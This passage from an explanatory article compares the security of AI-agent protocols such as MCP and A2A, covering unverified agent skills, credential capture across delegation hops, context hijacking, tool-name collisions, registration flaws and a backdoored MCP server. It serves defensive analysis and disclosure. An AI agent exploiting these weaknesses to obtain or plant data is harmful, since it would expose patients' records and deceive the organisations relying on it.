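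Both protocols also provide little information about each side's rules. MCP's scopes and A2A's access rules for individual skills limit what a caller may do, but they don't record how long the insurer may keep a diagnosis or in which country. Dave and colleagues had to write a set of rules on top of A2A so that nuclear regulators' agents would refuse contact when their procedures were incompatible.

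Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a broader argument in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can establish that an agent has technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who granted the authority had the power to do so. They are promoting their own architecture to fill this gap, and they expect a lot of a communication protocol. Telephone networks don't establish legal authority either, but people on a call can ask each other awkward questions, whereas agents will probably ask only what they are programmed to ask.

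Delegation is a problem for both protocols because few real tasks involve only two parties. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, notes that MCP's authorisation relationships may cross several services and organisations. MCP forbids a server to pass a client's token to the next service. This protects the token, but the next service needs separate evidence that the request originated with the patient. A2A authenticates each hop separately and has the same gap.

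The table compares the two core protocols. Developers can add more through extensions.

| | MCP, 28 July 2026 | A2A, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the client must prove | Nothing, unless the server uses authorisation; then a token for that server with every request | Whatever the server's card demands, with every request |
| What the server must prove | Nothing within MCP; over HTTPS, control of its web address | Control of its web address, but the client may skip the check |
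| Main optional protections | Authorisation as a whole | Signed Agent Cards |
| Evidence of the software running | None | None |
| Governance constraints | Scopes that limit actions | Access rules for each skill |
| Authority across several hops | Servers can't forward tokens; no record of the chain | Each hop authenticates separately; no record of the chain |

If the hospital is $A$ and the insurer is $B$ in the opening condition, A2A's mandatory rules cover part of $\text{Accept}_B(E_A)$, while MCP's cover neither side's acceptance. MCP requires a server to reject a request in a protocol version it doesn't support, but this tests whether message formats are compatible, not whether rules on patient data are.

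### Eleven weaknesses in A2A

The results in the table would improve if everyone followed every recommendation and turned on every optional protection. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that would be enough by looking for attacks that would still work when all parties, including the attacker, obeyed the whole A2A specification.

Researchers usually do this by turning a specification into a finite-state machine, which lists every situation an interaction can be in and every event that moves it from one to another. This is slow by hand, and an earlier project on mobile phone standards needed about 2,800 hours of expert labour. Lotfi and colleagues used language models for most of the work, and people checked the results between stages.

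1. The models went through version 1.0 of the specification twice, once for its data structures and once for its rules of behaviour. This produced 929 separate statements.
2. The models built a small machine for each of six stages, from discovery to termination, and joined them. After merging duplicates, they had 37 states and 76 transitions.
3. The models searched the machine for harmful paths, then tried to refute each one.

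A path counted as a weakness only if it defeated a security goal stated in the specification and no rule or recommendation blocked it. Eleven paths met both conditions, and three of them matter most for two-sided validation.

The first concerns skills. An agent writes its own card, and nothing in A2A verifies the skills it lists. If a dishonest company's agent says it can review orthopaedic claims and the insurer sends it the patient's file, the agent can keep the file and return an invented review without causing a protocol error. Signing the card wouldn't help, because the company would be signing its own false statement.

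The second weakness is that identity gets lost as a task passes from agent to agent. The hospital's agent passes a task to a billing contractor's agent, which passes it to the insurer's. If the insurer's agent pauses to ask for further credentials, the contractor's agent relays the request, and a dishonest contractor can keep a copy of any credentials the hospital supplies. The insurer authenticates only the contractor, so it can't tell whose authority the credentials represent or whether that person meant the contractor to have them.

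The third involves contexts. A2A groups related messages and tasks under a context identifier, so an agent can remember what a client said earlier. The specification doesn't tie the context to the client that started it. A second clinic that learned the hospital's identifier could use its own valid login at the insurer to send a message with that identifier, see information the hospital had supplied, and plant false statements that affect later answers.

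These problems differ in how hard they are to fix. The insurer needs only a few lines of code to record who opened each context and refuse everyone else. Following authority across hops requires the chains of signed delegation described in the identity view. Checking skills is harder still, because somebody has to test the agent and vouch for the result.

### How reliable the findings are

Lotfi and colleagues compared their method's output with a manual review by experts and report a precision of 73.3%. Precision is the share of reported weaknesses that turn out to be real, so roughly one report in four was a false alarm. That figure fits 15 reports of which the experts accepted 11. The paper also gives an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of real weaknesses that the method found:

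$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A precision of 0.733 and an $F_1$ score of 0.846 imply a recall of 1, meaning the method found every weakness the experts knew about. The experts could have missed some, so A2A may have more than 11 weaknesses.

The team also ran the first part of its method on 14 other protocols for which a benchmark supplies the correct state machines. It recovered 104 of 108 states but only 210 of 297 transitions, or about 71%. If the A2A model has similar gaps, the team may have missed harmful paths that run through the missing transitions.

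The false alarms matter less because the reports were reviewed. When the team gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without a state machine, the model proposed nine attacks over two runs, and all nine broke one of A2A's rules. A company that just asks a chatbot whether its protocol is secure is likely to get similar false alarms, although newer models may do better.

The study covers the specification, not the software that companies run. A developer can add an ownership check that the standard doesn't mention, and some probably have. But two organisations meeting for the first time can't count on that check, because a system can comply with A2A without it.

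Lotfi and colleagues reported the context weakness and the loss of identity between hops to A2A's maintainers, along with suggested fixes. The protocol's Technical Steering Committee has replied, and the researchers are working with the committee to change the specification.

### A comparison of four protocols

In a wider study, *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*, Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion by a different method. They examined MCP, A2A and two less familiar protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and identified 12 risks. They judged the likelihood and impact of each risk as a system is created, operated and updated. Three of the researchers work for Mastercard, which runs its own registry of agents.

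The 12 risks and A2ABreak's 11 weaknesses aren't directly comparable, because Lotfi and colleagues trace each weakness to a path through a model of one protocol, while Anbiaee and colleagues rate broad dangers across four protocols. The ratings are more useful for deciding where to look, and the traced paths are better evidence that a specification needs to change.

MCP doesn't require a client to validate which provider a tool belongs to. Suppose the hospital's agent has connected to the insurer and to a price-comparison service, and both offer a tool called `check_coverage`. The agent's software needs a rule for choosing between them, and a poor rule could send the diagnosis to the comparison service. In addition to giving ratings, Anbiaee and colleagues count how often a client runs the wrong provider's tool under several plausible rules. The error can happen even when both servers are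 genuine, with valid certificates, and accept valid tokens, so a check at the start of each connection wouldn't catch it.

ANP comes closest to treating both sides alike. Each agent controls its own decentralised identifier, which lets others find its public key without a shared identity provider. An agent also reads its counterpart's authentication requirements before sending a request. Agora lets agents negotiate the protocol itself by exchanging documents that describe how they will communicate. These documents could in principle include rules on retention or storage, but Agora's designers assumed that agents would cooperate and didn't specify what an attacker might do. According to Anbiaee and colleagues, neither protocol has had a rigorous security assessment, so the benefits of ANP's more balanced design are still mostly unproven.

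The paper describes A2A as using OAuth for "mutual agent authentication". This overstates what OAuth does, because an OAuth token gives the hospital no evidence about the insurer.

### What deployed servers do

A protocol with optional checks could still be safe in practice if nearly everyone used them, but the evidence on how many do is poor. A post by the company Hyrax (2026) repeats a figure from Astrix, a security vendor, that only 8.5% of MCP servers used OAuth. The figure is secondhand, and the post wrongly treats OAuth as already compulsory at the time. The figure also doesn't show how many servers failed to make checks, because a server without OAuth may check a fixed API key, which is weaker but better than nothing, and a server that runs locally over stdio isn't supposed to use OAuth at all.

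Bucknall and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues of remote MCP servers that do use authorisation. Of the servers tested, 96.6% had a flaw in Dynamic Client Registration, which lets an unknown client register with an authorisation server automatically.

Some of these flaws let an attacker intercept the one-time codes that agents exchange for tokens. For example, a fraudster might register a client under the hospital's name but give their own web address for the reply. If the server doesn't check the address, a patient who follows the correct procedure at the genuine insurer and approves the request will send the code to the fraudster.

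The percentage covers only servers whose developers had tried to secure them, so it doesn't measure how many servers have no authorisation. But it shows that a server listed as using OAuth can still have a serious mistake. Bucknall and colleagues report that the method was too demanding for server developers, who often lacked the expertise to implement it correctly.

MCP's maintainers have responded by moving to the published web address from the second step above. The authorisation server fetches the hospital's details from that address and checks where replies may go. A fraudster who copied the hospital's name would then also have to control its website or one of its approved reply addresses. But the old method remains available for compatibility. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, and their policy is to keep deprecated features for at least 12 months.

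In another case, the developer of an unofficial MCP server for Postmark, an email service, released 15 versions that earned users' trust, then added a back door that copied users' emails to an outside server. Authentication would have done little to help, because users were dealing with the same developer throughout. They needed evidence that the software had changed and that someone independent had examined the new version. MCP's version number is not enough, because the server reports it about itself.

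The size of the MCP ecosystem makes any later repair harder. MCP has tens of thousands of servers, and a 2026 study by Stein, cited by Bucknall and colleagues, counted more than 170,000 tools. These counts don't measure how many servers check their callers. Bucknall and colleagues say they haven't established that MCP already has a security deficit, but they argue that the conditions for one exist and call for measurements.

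### The case for optional checks

Protocol designers have good reasons to leave checks optional. There is no benefit in identifying the users of a weather forecast server, and requiring it to run an authorisation system would only discourage its developer. A tool that runs on the user's own laptop has different risks from one that serves strangers. Small developers can also make serious mistakes with complicated security, as the registration flaws show, so a compulsory rule could produce thousands of servers that formally comply but are still insecure.

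The defenders add that deployers know their own risks and can supply the checks the protocol leaves out. A hospital can put its agents behind a gateway that refuses unsigned cards. MCP now puts the name of the requested tool in a header, and Model Context Protocol notes that a gateway can use it to decide whether to allow a request. The maintainers also offer an extension that lets large companies manage authorisation centrally.

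This argument works best inside a single organisation. The hospital can make its own gateway strict, but it has no control over how the insurer configures its gateway. If the insurer leaves authorisation off, the hospital will still get its answers and may not be able to tell from the exchange that anyone else could get them too.

A dispute over stdio shows how responsibility can fall to the people least prepared for it. In April 2026, the security company OX Security disclosed that MCP's official software passes start-up commands from a client's settings to the operating system without validating them. An attacker who can change the settings can therefore run any program on the machine. One proposed remedy was to launch only verified servers. Anthropic replied that MCP's design relies on the settings being trustworthy, so each application's developer must protect them. That position is defensible,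 since an attacker who can rewrite a program's settings has often already compromised the machine. The remedy would also have stopped every existing stdio server from starting until its developer published the required description, and that disruption grows with each new server.

Web encryption was also slow to spread. Bucknall and colleagues recount that the standards were complete by 2000, yet in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default. Certificates cost money and were difficult to install, and sites lost little by going without them. Encryption became normal because a service called Let's Encrypt made certificates cheap and easy to get, browsers began to warn people about insecure sites, and the US government required encryption on all federal websites.

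This counts against the hope that deployers will add security once a protocol is popular. It also gives some support to the case for optional checks, because the web grew quickly and eventually became encrypted, mostly without a rule in the protocol itself. For MCP, Bucknall and colleagues suggest free tools that scan and certify servers, official software that warns users before it connects to an unverified server, and purchasing rules for governments and large companies. The warning could probably have the quickest effect, since most developers accept the defaults. It would also make the client check the server, which is the half of two-sided validation that both protocols treat least strictly.

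A compulsory rule could be narrower than the one the defenders fear. It could exempt local tools and public information, and require both sides to authenticate each other before an agent sends personal data or commits money to another organisation. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, so the same body now looks after both protocols and could encourage a common rule. It can't simply impose one on MCP, because MCP's core maintainers have the final say over its technical direction.

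The hospital can program its scheduling agent to withhold the diagnosis from any server that lacks a valid certificate for an address on the insurance regulator's register. Insurers that wanted the hospital's business would then have to register their addresses with the regulator, whether or not MCP or A2A required it.
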